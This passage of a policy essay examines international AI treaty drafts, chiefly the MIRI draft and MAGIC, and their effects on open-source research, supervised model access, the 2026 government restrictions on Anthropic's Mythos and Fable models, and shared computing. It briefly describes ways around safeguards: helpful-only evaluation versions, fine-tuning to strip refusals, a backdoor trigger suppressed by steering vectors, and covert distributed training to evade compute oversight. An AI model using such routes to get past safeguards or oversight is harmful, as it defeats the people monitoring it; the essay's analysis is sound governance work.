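Even the word "efficient" needs a definition. In 2022 a Stanford-led team published FlashAttention, a way to organise the transformer's calculations so that chips spend less time moving data. It made training up to three times as fast for one small model without reducing the number of operations. An official who measures efficiency in FLOP would therefore see no gain, even though sixteen unmonitored chips could do much more training in a month.

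If Research Controls put the method in the controlled category, the group could continue under monitoring. It could presumably publish too, because the publication ban applies only to banned research. If the division banned the method, the group would have to stop the work and could not publish the paper. The draft sets no deadline for the review.

The same could happen to a group that never meant to study efficiency. Researchers building a permitted medical model might find a training method that also works for language models. Article IX requires each state to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. The team could report its finding safely but might then have to leave the central method out of its paper.

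### Training across scattered computers

Volunteers who want to train models together on their own computers are in the weakest position. Article VIII restricts research on decentralised training that would enable superintelligence development outside monitored facilities. A project that aims to do large-scale training outside them very likely falls under this restriction, whatever its motives and even if its first models are small.

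The drafters restrict this research because their inspections depend on large training runs being confined to a limited number of known buildings. Kembery likewise warns that decentralised training would make small models easier to hide from compute-based oversight. In April 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a post on whether covert distributed training could undermine international restrictions.

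Neither exemption helps the volunteers. Their work isn't specific to an application, and Article IV, paragraph 4 can exempt a training run but not a line of research. They can ask Research Controls whether their project is controlled or banned, but the draft gives them no reason to expect that it would only be controlled. The objection about concentration of power is strongest here, because companies that own data centres would keep them, under inspection, while people who can't afford one would lose the chance to develop a substitute.

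### Teaching and publishing

Once Research Controls has banned a line of work, Article VIII, paragraph 4 forbids nearly every way of assisting it, including funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. If Anyone Builds It has the same list. Scher and colleagues made theirs long so that nobody could evade the ban by dividing the work between countries. Their example is a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

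The list covers most of what a university department does. A professor could not supervise a doctoral thesis on a banned method or explain it in a seminar. Courses on existing methods are presumably allowed, since approved training runs need people who know the whitelisted techniques. The draft is less clear about methods published shortly before the agreement that Research Controls then bans. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication and funding, so the rules might affect academics before companies.

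Penalties under Article IX must be proportionate but strong enough to deter. In a footnote, the drafters suggest that states could explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers' deliberate attempts to build superintelligence. Ordinary academics would not face that charge, but a university's lawyers might still advise against projects near the limit of permitted research when that limit is unclear.

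American researchers could challenge the ban in court. *Restricting Dangerous Research* recounts two cases from when the United States treated encryption software as a munition. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he would have to register as an arms dealer and obtain an export licence to publish his encryption code internationally. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, could not discuss technical details of encryption with foreign students. Both won rulings that the Constitution protects source code as speech, Bernstein in 1996 and Junger in 2000. The essay concludes that courts would probably not let the government stop individuals from publishing algorithmic advances.

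The cases don't justify that much confidence. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that the Bernstein case never reached the Supreme Court and isn't strongly binding. The appeals court in Junger's case also accepted that national security can outweigh free speech. Scher's own precedent is the American law that makes nuclear-weapons information secret from the moment someone thinks of it. That law is no more settled, because the government dropped the main case before a higher court could rule. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) studies the litigation risks of a classification scheme for AI research, including free-speech challenges, and finds that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers implement it carefully. A ban on specific methods, with stated reasons and a right of appeal, would stand a better chance in court than Article VIII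 as written.

### Openness against the limits on compute

The drafters restrict research because they expect better algorithms to make a limit on compute less effective. Kembery cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of today's sixteen after four doublings, or 2.8 years, which would undermine the sixteen-chip rule. The estimate's range is 5.3 to 13 months, so this could take between 21 months and a little over four years.

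Progress might be much faster. In December 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that the compute later developers need to match an existing ability may fall by as much as 60 times a year, which it calls catch-up progress. At that rate, an ability that required sixteen chips would require only one about eight months later.

If nothing slowed that trend, Scher and colleagues argue, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too. They doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. This is the draft's best argument for people who value open models, because the alternative to restricting a fairly small number of researchers could be monitoring everyone's computer. MIRI has also accepted limits on its own openness. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*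 (2018) reported that MIRI had become the first group to break with computer science's tradition of openness by deciding not to publish all of its findings. MIRI already feared that open publication could speed progress towards superintelligence.

Open-source researchers answer that the field finds its mistakes through publication. In 2021, Google researchers rebuilt many published modifications to the transformer and found that most made no meaningful difference. In 2024, a team at Epoch AI reconstructed data from a chart in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper and showed that one of the paper's three estimates of how to divide compute between model size and training text didn't fit that data. Both checks relied on published work. Research Controls would need the same kind of check, because it can't tell a dangerous method from a useless one by reading the inventor's claims. The drafters also took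 their own figure for algorithmic progress from a published study.

The objection doesn't defeat the drafters' argument, because open checking helps everyone find the methods that work, and those can be dangerous. But it does show that a broad ban would harm the regulator as well as science. Article XIII partly makes up for this by letting the technical body test models that developers train under the agreement. These tests would reveal some progress, but much less about methods that nobody has permission to use.

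The restrictions would also have to stop people who don't intend to obey them. *Restricting Dangerous Research* argues that early nuclear secrecy worked because the key facts were hard to rediscover, censors could recognise them, and bomb-makers needed large, conspicuous facilities. All three conditions hold less well for AI algorithms. The essay also notes that when biologists paused genetic-engineering experiments in the 1970s, Soviet scientists continued theirs. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and isn't sure the proposed methods would work.

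If covert research continued, a ban on publication would make it harder for outsiders to notice it or judge its progress. Replication inside the controlled category would reduce this problem, because a second team from another country, with access to the full code and data, could test a method before officials decided whether to ban it. The draft already requires governments to make controlled research available for review, so negotiators would only have to extend that access to a few outside researchers. Many of these researchers would accept the arrangement reluctantly, since they could check the result but might never be allowed to tell their students about it.

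## Supervised access in place of published weights

A researcher who can't obtain a model's weights may still be able to study the model on its owner's computers. The owner keeps the weights and decides whether each outsider may question the model, retrain a copy of it or record the signals inside it. The policy literature calls this structured access, after Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), which argued that better interfaces could recover some advantages of open-source software, such as the ability to modify it and see how it works. In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues recommended supervised and staged access as alternatives to publishing the weights of the most capable models. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what kinds of access outside researchers would need.

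The owner of a model can withdraw supervised access if something goes wrong. This gives treaty drafters a reason to favour it, and it is also why open-source developers dislike it.

### From a chat window to a full download

| Level | What an outsider can do | Research it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts and read the answers | Finding ways around safeguards, comparing models, testing for dangerous abilities |
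| Fine-tuning through an interface | Submit training examples and use the altered model on the owner's servers | Adapting a model to a language or subject, testing whether retraining removes its refusals |
| Reading activations | Record the model's internal signals, and sometimes change them | Interpretability, more thorough safety tests |
| Secure on-site research | Work with weights, code or training data in a place the owner controls | Audits of how a company built a model |
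| Staged release | Use a smaller or restricted version first and fuller ones later | Watching for misuse before the strongest version is public |
| Full weights | Run, alter and keep the model | All of the above, plus repeating an experiment years later without permission |

Staged release concerns only the timing of a release, so an owner can combine it with any of the other levels. In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and looked for signs of misuse between releases.

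Researchers can learn a good deal from sampling a model if its owner cooperates. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators can use a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, with the safety filters switched off. This shows them roughly what the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards. Access to the model's written reasoning also helps them tell whether it is unable to do a task or is declining to. Ordinary customers don't get a helpful-only version, and query limits may leave them with too few answers for reliable statistics.

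Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. A researcher learns more from seeing that the model gave the correct answer a 30% probability than from seeing one wrong answer. But these probabilities can also help a competitor work out the model's size and design, which is one reason companies restrict them.

People use the term "white-box access" in different ways. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in it, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with training data and source code. A treaty that promised white-box access would therefore need to list the permitted operations.

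Researchers also need time and documents. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They propose simple queries for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when the result will decide whether a company deploys the model. They also want companies to keep old versions available so that researchers can repeat experiments on them.

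The engineering for deeper remote access already exists, at least for open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a service that hosts large open-weight models for researchers who can't afford to run them. A researcher writes an experiment as a list of operations on the model's internal signals, and the server runs it and returns the results. The service can't offer this for GPT-4 or Claude because their owners keep the weights private. Shevlane had suggested a similar arrangement for closed models, in which the researcher uploads an analysis tool and the developer runs it.

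Few closed-model companies offer anything like this to the public. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found their interfaces too shallow or inflexible for many kinds of outside research, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, access still depends on the developer's discretion. Companies have some good reasons for caution, since an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and that knowledge could leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Some more ambitious technical solutions are less practical. For example, secure enclaves let an evaluator compute on a model without seeing it, but they still require every party to be online at once.

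### What the drafts give researchers

Most of the access the drafts provide is for officials and auditors. Scholefield and colleagues give safety institutes partial access to a model's internals, Aguirre requires independent audits for riskier systems, and the MIRI draft lets its technical body test models that developers train under the agreement.

Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous progress while preserving access to current, safe applications. Under their draft, a company could keep selling access to a chatbot it had already trained, and people whose chips have to move into a declared facility could still use them remotely. Scher and colleagues also hope for tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that can distinguish running a model from training one, which would allow more use with fewer inspections.

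The MIRI draft gives researchers no right to look inside somebody else's model and no remedy if a company refuses access. This omission would matter more under a halt. Today, a researcher who can't get into a closed model can usually wait a few months for an open one of similar strength. Once nobody may train above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, no new open model can catch up by using more compute, so the best closed models from the day the treaty is signed might stay out of reach for decades, even for the alignment researchers whose work is meant to end the halt.

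Negotiators could require owners of exempt closed models to offer fine-tuning and activation access to accredited researchers, and let the technical body settle disputes. This would also help with adding up successive fine-tuning runs, because a company hosting the model can log every one. But accreditation would need care. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends standard protocols for giving academics structured access, and asks how to keep such programmes from entrenching the position of the most advantaged institutions.

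### Openness by tiers

*Beyond the Binary* proposes basing each model's openness on its demonstrated safety. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote the paper in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in 2026. Safety institutes would set thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models, including many existing ones, could remain fully open. For models above the thresholds that would still be useful to science, CFG suggests two restricted channels: downloads for researchers with verified credentials, and sandboxes where people can work with a model without receiving its weights.

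The proposal addresses an inconsistency in risk testing. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general benchmark. CFG acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, but under a common standard both models would at least have undergone the same tests.

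Checked downloads are closer than sandboxes to what open-source researchers want, but they are riskier. CFG takes the idea of checked downloads from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved scientists. One careless or dishonest recipient can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model, so a checked download is safe only if the developer could tolerate full publication. Sandboxes avoid this problem but make researchers depend on a host again.

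*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) applies a similar idea to AI services. People could use deliberately limited systems anonymously, but they would have to register to use stronger ones and belong to a vetted organisation to use frontier models. Registration is reasonable for a hosted service, but it does little to control access to downloadable weights, because a registered user can pass them on.

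CFG also admits that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. It considers this the natural result of taking risk seriously. Open-source developers would see it as confirmation that tiers only postpone their objection.

### Opening a model after some years

A second proposal would give the developer a temporary monopoly. It comes from a flow chart, often called the Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint, by the researcher Shahar Avin. The chart is undated but cites papers from July 2023, so he finished it then or later. *AI Regulation* sets out rules for one country's civilian models, from permission to train to public release.

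Under this scheme, a developer with permission to train a high-risk model first builds a small version for outside testing, then trains larger ones and submits copies along the way. After further tests and public consultation, the developer sells access through something like a monitored API. The competition authority and a central risk body agree on the length of this exclusive period, which lasts "some years". Then an outside auditor assesses the model again, taking into account what people have learned from using it and how society has changed. If the auditor finds it safe, the developer or someone else releases it as open source. If not, a national body or an international consortium takes it over and operates it.

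Avin borrowed the idea from drug patents, which expire and allow cheap generic versions. In an unrestricted race, this would offer open-source users very little, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones and a model made public after three years would be obsolete. Under a halt, the same rule would be worth much more, because an old closed model might still be among the best. Companies and governments would also have had those years to fix the software flaws that the model could find.

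The rule would also address concentration of power better than supervised access alone, because the company's control would have an end date. But publication could not be undone, and under a long halt people would have decades to find new ways of using the model. Drafters of a treaty for such a halt might well prefer the consortium.

### Small stand-ins for large models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that any developer releasing a frontier model should also publish a small "analog" of it. They work at Martian, a company that studies how models function. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters, a closely matching design and the same training data. The developer would also train it to imitate the large model's output, a process called distillation. The developer would have to publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence within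 one to three months of deploying the large model, with documentation and training scripts.

The proposal depends on whether safety methods developed on the small model also work on the large one. One of its main pieces of evidence is research on steering vectors by Narmeen Oozeer, one of the paper's authors, and others. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal signals to make some behaviour more or less likely. The team planted a back door in a model with half a billion parameters, so that a trigger set off unwanted behaviour, and found a vector that suppressed that behaviour. They then trained a small network to translate the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. In both models, the translated vector cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to less than 5%, about as well as vectors made for those models did.

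A separate study by Lee and others moved seven steering vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, where they worked much like vectors made for that model. Both studies cost under $80 in computing time.

These results are encouraging, but the larger model was never more than about eight times the size of the smaller one, while the proposal allows the frontier model to be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. Lee's team found that models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters arrange their representations of tokens in similar ways, which makes transfer over a larger gap more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite an OpenAI experiment in which a small model supervised GPT-4, and report that GPT-4 recovered over 90% of its performance. OpenAI itself made a more modest claim, that on language tasks GPT-4 typically reached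 about the level of GPT-3.5.

Their cost estimate also looks too low. It puts an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, including about $70,000 for 5,700 chip-hours of training from scratch. If the chips are H100s, as the hourly price suggests, they could process only about 420 billion tokens in that time, even at full 16-bit speed. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion. At $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency Ai2 achieved with Olmo 3, training on that much text would cost about $1.3 million, which a frontier company could still easily afford.

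The MIRI draft could restrict the training of analogs, because an analog is a new model. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the smallest permitted analog would have 14 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is over the draft's ceiling. Companies would have to train their analogs before the agreement took effect or use less text.

Analogs would be most useful for interpretability and for developing safeguards, since researchers could do anything they liked with a model closely related to the one they wanted to understand. Analogs would be much less useful for measuring danger, because if a small model can't write a working cyberattack, evaluators still learn little about whether its larger relative can. Small businesses could run analogs without depending on anyone, but control of the large model would not change.

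### Howard's case against interfaces

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that restricting people to using models through interfaces would make powerful AI more dangerous. He was answering a white paper on licensing by researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen, and that a regulator who insists on such a guarantee will end up allowing the public only a narrow, filtered service.

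The people inside the company still have the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows. Anyone else who wants comparable power will train their own model, steal the weights, or try to get a job at one of the companies or agencies in control. Howard concludes that the strongest technology would end up with the richest and least scrupulous people, who might become more powerful than any state. He would rather regulate harmful uses and hold those responsible liable.

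A halt on training weakens part of this argument. Under the MIRI draft, a company couldn't use its best model to build a much larger one, and research restrictions would limit other improvements. The rivals Howard describes, with $100 million to spend, couldn't lawfully train their own models either. But the companies would keep whatever lead they had when the treaty was signed, and stealing weights would become more attractive because nobody could train new models of that size.

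Publishing the weights would reduce the imbalance, because users wouldn't need the developer's consent. But some imbalance would remain, since under the MIRI draft the largest open models would mostly have to run in declared data centres.

### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organisations that could use it for defence. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* observed that Anthropic had decided this alone, and that no government could have stopped it from doing the opposite. The US government had also come to depend on a company it was openly in dispute with. Howard had predicted something close to this, although no licensing law had caused it.

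The government soon began to influence who could use Mythos. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reported on 30 April that officials had told Anthropic they disagreed with its plan to admit roughly 70 more companies and organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* put the planned total at about 120. The account, from an anonymous official, describes an objection, not a legal order. Officials were reportedly concerned about security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without impairing the government's own use of the model.

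On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

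In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an analysis from India, Reddy doubts that such a scheme can stay voluntary. The test is classified, so a developer has to take part to find out whether its model is covered. Cooperation is also commercially valuable because the government helps choose early users. Reddy concedes that a company could decline and bet that nothing would happen, but thinks this unlikely after the events of that June.

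On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government sent it an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone.

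The directive treated access to a model through an API as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had previously held, in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the European Commission had only recently gained access to the company's latest models and had to work out what the directive meant for Europeans.

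On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for nearly three weeks. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give the government earlier access to new models and a significant share of computing power for testing and research.

OpenAI had a milder experience the same month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a small group of government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch after more testing. A White House official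 disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

These events strongly support the dependence objection. Paying customers who had done nothing wrong lost a model overnight because of an order to its provider. The restriction also affected American users whom the directive didn't target. Open weights stayed available, and Anthropic found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws that had prompted the directive and produce the same demonstration attack, so users of open weights still had that ability. But they had no substitute for the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, the sort of capability that a halt on training would leave only a few companies with.

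Howard was right that power would concentrate, but the state took a larger share of it than he had foreseen. He expected companies with full models to gain an advantage even over governments. In April that looked right, but by June the government was deciding who could use models whose weights it didn't hold. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the state's control to keep growing, and reports that the administration refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly describes how the question of who may use these models has moved from open politics into national security.

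The same events also support supervised access. After the directive, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and applied it to every Fable 5 user at once, though this also led to more refusals of harmless requests. No developer can do that for weights people have already downloaded. Supervision was far from perfect, since unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, but a company can at least close an account.

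A treaty could make supervised access more dependable than it was that June. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Negotiators could require written reasons, a deadline for review and equal treatment of users from all member states. They could also have a second country host a copy of each important model. The MIRI draft contains none of these protections, so it would leave a hospital in Kenya that relied on an American model exposed to the same kind of order. Until an agreement allowed larger training runs again, nobody could lawfully train a replacement above the ceiling without a special exemption.

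## Shared computing and benefit-sharing clauses

A state that joins one of these treaties gives up the chance to build its own frontier AI, and so do its companies and universities. MIRI describes the race as a coordination problem in which nobody gains from a rogue superintelligence, but each country has a reason to keep developing more capable AI because of its benefits. Drafters therefore offer something in return, such as a share of the benefits, a joint laboratory or permission to buy chips.

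The offers are much vaguer than the restrictions. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that AI's potential benefits had received less attention in international governance than its dangers. For an open-source group that can no longer train a large model, the value of an offer depends on who owns the computers, who decides which projects run on them, what those projects may train and whether they may publish the results.

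### Promises to share

Article VII of Miotti's 2023 treaty is a single sentence, under which states are to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI globally. It sets no amount or deadline and doesn't mention computing. A country that received nothing could object only that the others hadn't collaborated in good faith.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, makes sharing the benefits of AI one of its main objectives and leaves the details to later protocols. Climate negotiators have used the same two-step design for decades. Rich countries met their best-known climate finance pledge, $100 billion a year by 2020, two years late, even though it specified an amount.

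The MIRI draft and If Anyone Builds It mention benefits in their preambles, where states say they are "seeking to preserve access" to them. Both follow the preamble of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which says that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members. But that treaty also has a binding provision, Article IV, which recognises each member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help one another with equipment and information. Neither AI draft has an equivalent article.

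Nuclear diplomacy also has an example of a real allocation. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium, of known size, in Kazakhstan. A member whose fuel supply is cut off can buy from the reserve if it meets published conditions. An equivalent for AI would set aside a stated number of chip-hours.

### A single laboratory above the cap

The most detailed and most centralised plan for sharing is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). It proposes one international laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a compute cap, with a suggested cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks.

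MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to reproduce their abilities using designs that researchers can understand and keep within limits. If that worked, it would slowly move on to more capable models. If it couldn't prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate groups and undergo strict background checks and lifestyle monitoring. Anyone who leaked classified information could go to prison, and non-compete clauses would keep former staff out of similar projects. The paper suggests a neutral location, such as Singapore.

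Member states would at first receive research results rather than models. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the earliest results to be scientific, such as a cure for cancer or successors to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Once found, these cost almost nothing to share with another country. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, member states might deploy them and would have to divide the profits fairly. The paper gives no formula for dividing them, and countries outside the consortium would have no claim to a share.

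Open-source developers would learn little from MAGIC about how to train models, because the laboratory would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. Some of this research, for example, would look for ways to get the same abilities from smaller opaque models. If such a method leaked, others could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable.

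The plan's only offer of computing is in a footnote. In some versions, MAGIC would run a "compute bank", a central stock of chips that outsiders could use remotely while its staff monitored their work. The footnote doesn't specify the bank's size or who would be eligible. The cap would presumably apply to the bank's users too.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralising safety research could slow it down, because a variety of independent groups would probably make faster progress. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though it would be harder to secure. They also expect security to limit who can take part, so only a few researchers, chosen partly for their nationality, would work on the most advanced systems, while many countries would observe the moratorium.

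### The case against an exempt laboratory

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) also makes MAGIC a regulator. MAGIC would set the cap, revise it as algorithms improved, and certify the national regulators who supervise training runs just below it. The only developer allowed to exceed the cap would therefore decide how low to set it for everyone else. Even if MAGIC's staff were honest, outsiders would have trouble telling a safety decision from one that protected its monopoly. The United States had a similar problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

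Miotti's treaty, from the same year, lacks the exemption. Article II bans both civilian and military development above the cap. Article VI calls for states to negotiate the creation of an agency to study highly powerful systems. The agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Until then, the text doesn't allow it to train any model that others may not.

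Some supporters of a cap think exempting an international laboratory would be a serious mistake. They want a cap because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and they argue that the laboratory wouldn't know either. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If exceeding it might not be safe, the laboratory shouldn't do so either. Governments would also be less likely to accept a treaty that lets somebody else exceed the cap than one that binds everyone.

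MAGIC's defenders can partly answer that who builds the system does affect the risk, because a laboratory without competitors could spend years on each step, while a company that did so would lose its customers. But the lack of competition helps only if the laboratory stops when it should, which is hard for people who have devoted their careers to a project. Isolating the network makes theft and escape less likely, but it doesn't establish that a model is safe. The exemption would be easier to defend if a separate body, with no stake in the laboratory's success, had to approve each increase in scale.

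Scher and colleagues would postpone any joint project. They reject MAGIC as an alternative, and they mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

*A Narrow Path* would start a joint laboratory earlier, setting up GUARD alongside other international institutions in its second phase. In the last phase, researchers would develop a science of intelligence and methods for keeping transformative AI under human control. A reader commenting online described the plan's core idea as an AI Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD sell shares and API subscriptions to win over the industry. Shares would let outsiders benefit financially, but they would also create investors who wanted faster development. API subscribers would get only supervised access, with the problems of dependence it brings.

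### What members get under the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the main benefit of joining the treaty is permission to have AI chips. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve chip sales within and between member states by default, and refuse sales to anyone else by default. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to obtain, because the United States and China would both have to agree to each transfer, even to another member.

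The drafters count being able to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. Under Article XII, such responses can include sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware, so much of the benefit is avoiding a threat that the agreement itself authorises. Non-members could still rent chips in member states through the cloud, under monitoring, unless the coalition banned that too, so joining might change very little for a university in a small country.

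The draft doesn't provide computing for people who can't afford it. Companies and individuals would still own their chips. The members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the coalition's regular budget, but the draft reserves none of that money for computing. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and modest expansion, which might keep prices high.

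Pooling appears in an appendix that describes how countries might reach the agreement in stages. In the second stage, they would set up "pooled resource mechanisms" so that a country could benefit from AI without the cost of a fully independent programme. In the third, the United States, China and others would invest in shared research infrastructure. The fifteen articles would take effect in the fourth stage, and none of them mentions a pool. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, so no country could rely on it when deciding whether to give up its own programme.

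| Proposal | Who owns the chips | Who decides how they are used | What users may train | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Existing owners | Owners, under national rules | Models up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Not addressed |
| MAGIC | The consortium, for frontier work | The consortium | Larger models inside MAGIC; up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP elsewhere | After vetting, for MAGIC's own work |
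| MIRI draft | Existing owners | Owners, under inspection | Models up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with approval above 10<sup>22</sup> | Allowed, except for banned research |

### How much computing public programmes provide

Existing public programmes suggest what a pool might offer. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on government and company computers. In 2023, a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The pilot that began in January 2024 was much smaller, with a total speed of about 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, roughly that of 3,800 H100s. California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage, because the 2025 law behind it set up a group to design a public cluster but provided no money to build one.

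The European Union's plans are much larger. In February 2025, the European Commission announced AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, backed at first by a €20 billion fund.

The MIRI draft would limit training a model to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If all the machines in the NAIRR pilot could work as one, which they can't, they would take about ten days to perform that many at the efficiency Ai2 achieved with Olmo 3. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would take about nine hours, and about a year to reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Under the MIRI draft, a gigafactory could therefore quickly train models of the maximum legal size, but never the larger models that justify building it.

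Individual users get far less. The EU also runs smaller centres called AI factories, which in 2025 offered start-ups and other small firms up to 50,000 chip-hours through a fast-track application. Suppose a Spanish start-up uses the whole allocation on H100s in Barcelona, at 31% of their 16-bit peak speed, which is about what Ai2 managed:

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s × 0.31 ≈ 5.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

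A single training run using that much computing would be more than five times the MIRI draft's threshold for approval and about one-eighteenth of its ceiling. The start-up would have free time on a publicly owned European machine, but an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. ControlAI's rules wouldn't require a training licence.

Public computing can already support much larger projects than the MIRI draft would allow. The Apertus training run, on Switzerland's national supercomputer, used nearly seven times the compute the draft permits. Under the draft, a shared pool could not offer a university a run of that size without a special exemption.

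Under a low cap, computing might not be the main shortage. Renting chips for the largest lawful run would cost at most about $1.8 million at the prices used earlier. Companies that could no longer train frontier models would have spare chips, so rental prices would probably fall unless the council held down chip production. Small groups would still need staff to deal with inspectors, and a pool could employ people to prepare their applications.

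A pool would be more useful for running existing models, such as Kimi K3, that are too large for an unmonitored cluster. It could host them and let researchers record their internal signals, as the NDIF service already does for some open models. Researchers would then depend on the pool instead of the model's developer.

### Whether a pool spreads power

Miotti argues that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of the most powerful AI. A few companies now make most of the decisions, and smaller countries have little influence over them. Hausenloy and colleagues add that developing countries are likely to suffer some of the worst harm from dangerous AI. Membership would give these countries a formal role they now lack, which addresses part of the concentration objection.

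Their influence would depend on voting rules, and neither paper proposes any. If the United States and China had vetoes, as they do in the MIRI draft, the other members might have little more say than they have now. If every member had one vote, the countries with most of the chips might refuse to join.

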